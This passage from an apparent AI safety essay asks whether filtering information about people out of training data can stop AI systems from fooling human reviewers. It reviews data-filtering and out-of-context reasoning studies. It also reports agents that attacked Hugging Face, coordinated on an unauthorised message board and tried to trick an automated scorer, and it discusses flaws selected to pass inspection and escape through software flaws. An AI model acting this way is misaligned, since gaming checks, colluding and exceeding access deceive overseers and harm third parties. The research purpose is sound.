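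Persuasion in words also requires a lot of information. At Mollica and Piantadosi's figure of about 300 bits per word, even a crude argument with a vocabulary of 500 words would need about 150,000 bits. A system that returns only drawings and tables doesn't need that information. But if developers want a written report, they have to give the system a language, and with it much of what the language's speakers know about one another.

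An AI system that already has a general model of people needs only a few more bits of information to flatter someone, but could use almost none of that information without the model. For example, the six facts that helped GPT-4 in Salvi and colleagues' debates would be useless to a system that had never learned what a voter is.

Withholding information about people protects much less against flawed work that passes inspection. A system can infer some weaknesses that any limited reviewer would have, and training on reviewers' verdicts can select for flaws they miss, even if the system has no information about why they miss them. This is also the danger closest to the transit reviewer's job.

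Withholding information about people doesn't prevent the dangers in the last row, which don't involve deceiving anyone. A tunnel may flood because neither the system nor the reviewer understood the local soil, or a system may escape from its computer through a software flaw. A good understanding of physics and software can make the escape more likely. Limiting what a system can do, for example by letting it submit only proofs to a checking program, protects against some of these dangers.

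Bugs cut across this classification. Ignorance can't prevent a reversed goal, but it limits how precisely the resulting behaviour could hurt people.

### Does filtering training data work?

The best evidence that developers can keep knowledge out of a model comes from research on dangerous biology and medicine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A looser version used a small language model to select which of the final-phase documents containing suspicious terms to keep.

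The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to rate each answer separately, and their general abilities showed no measurable loss. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the models learned the dangerous material.

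O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens isn't much, since an attacker who can do a little training can usually do more. They expect the shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle. The collection of 24,453 documents they used for the attack and its tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce.

The researchers also mixed false biology into the training data, hoping that false beliefs would be a better safeguard than ignorance. It didn't help much, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit clues in the test questions. If the same thing happened with information about people, a system trained on false accounts of its reviewers might learn that reviewers exist and are worth thinking about.

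Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a history article could lose its sentence about a vaccine and keep the rest. Token filtering harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering that removed the same amount of medical ability.

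The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging. However, larger models also needed less retraining to recover the missing ability, as a share of the computing power originally used to train them.

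Another of their results bears on Garrabrant's argument about telling subjects apart. A simple probe of a filtered model's internal activity distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as a probe of an unfiltered model, but it did noticeably worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Perhaps monitoring could likewise separate physics from people more easily than it could separate topics within one subject. This is only an analogy, because the probe identified a text's subject, not a model's plans.

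### From medicine to people

Evidence that filtering training data works for biology may not apply to information about people. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with tendencies such as producing toxic text, which require no precise knowledge and which filtering suppresses less reliably. A filter might remove facts about a particular reviewer, because they are precise and rare. But general facts about people appear throughout human writing, and a filter strict enough to remove them might leave very little text.

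Technical writing also contains information about people. A published proof leaves out steps that its author expected readers to accept. A system trained on thousands of human proofs could learn which steps readers will accept without seeing them, which is close to knowing where they wouldn't notice a mistake. A filter that looks for psychology would not flag these proofs.

Models can also learn from very small amounts of leftover data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from phrases in a few of the English documents it was trained on.

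Filtering also depends on accurate labels for huge collections of text, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies as a critical weakness. The paper discusses methods that instead steer unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of parameters during training, so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. Unwanted text that nobody labelled tends to affect the same parameters. In one experiment the paper cites, such a method still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, where filtering fails. To remove knowledge about people this way, developers would still have to separate it from the knowledge the system needs for its work, and nobody has shown that they can.

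The 7,000-fold setback also describes a model's average performance across a whole field, but fooling a reviewer may take only one fact. The networks that Ji-An and colleagues used to predict choices needed only a few hundred bits. A model could do badly at psychology overall and still have learned that people skim long tables. Testing this would require filtering out information about people and then checking whether the model could predict specific reviewing mistakes.

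A developer could avoid the need for filtering by not using human data. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They also argued that developers should decide early whether to build human models, because these are best done either very well or not at all. A language model trained on partly filtered data still models people, but not very well.

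### Filling the gaps from scattered hints

A system might also reconstruct a fact that a filter had removed. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by giving GPT-3.5 extra training on the distances between well-known cities and hidden cities with code names such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city, and no example gave its real name. After about 5,000 examples per hidden city, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

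Other models worked out from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased, or wrote out a mathematical function when given only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. But the results were unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures, and the model failed completely on some functions.

The experiment also shows that a fact can take few bits to describe but much more data to learn. Choosing one city from a list of 1,000 takes 10 bits, and anyone with a globe could identify the city from a few accurate distances. The model was trained on thousands of distances and still didn't always identify it correctly. The model had also already learned about Paris, so it only had to connect the code name to the city. A restricted system would have no existing concept of a tired reviewer to connect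 its hints to.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) finds that language models can use facts from earlier in their training data to make sense of examples they see later. It also discusses earlier experiments in which models described the behaviour they were being trained to produce. If models could also use earlier facts to understand overseers' verdicts, one sentence about hurried reviewers in the early data might later help a system interpret thousands of approvals. Nobody seems to have tested this with facts about overseers.

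### Systems that can look things up

All these methods control what a system learns in training, but a system may also receive information while it works. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions with a passage containing the answer, the models did well. An additional safeguard prevented this by disrupting how the models handled the topic, but it failed when the researchers supplied the passages and also retrained the models. They suggest that the models' ability to use supplied facts may also be useful, because a company could give sensitive material only to trusted users. Developers of a transit system could similarly provide facts about people only for the tasks that need them.

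The problem is harder when a system can search for information itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on a set of hacking challenges called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a shared message board nobody had authorised. The three investigators, working for the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

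An automated scorer judged the agents' solutions. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, much of the message board activity was about tricking this scorer into passing solutions to "impossible" challenges. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked.

These agents lacked information about the scorer that judged their work, and they tried very hard to get it. However, they were not restricted systems, and the scorer was a program, not a person.

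Withholding information about people has to cover everything an AI system can reach while it works, as well as its training data. An AI transit system with a web browser could find its reviewer's past decisions in the city's public records, even if its training data never mentioned her.
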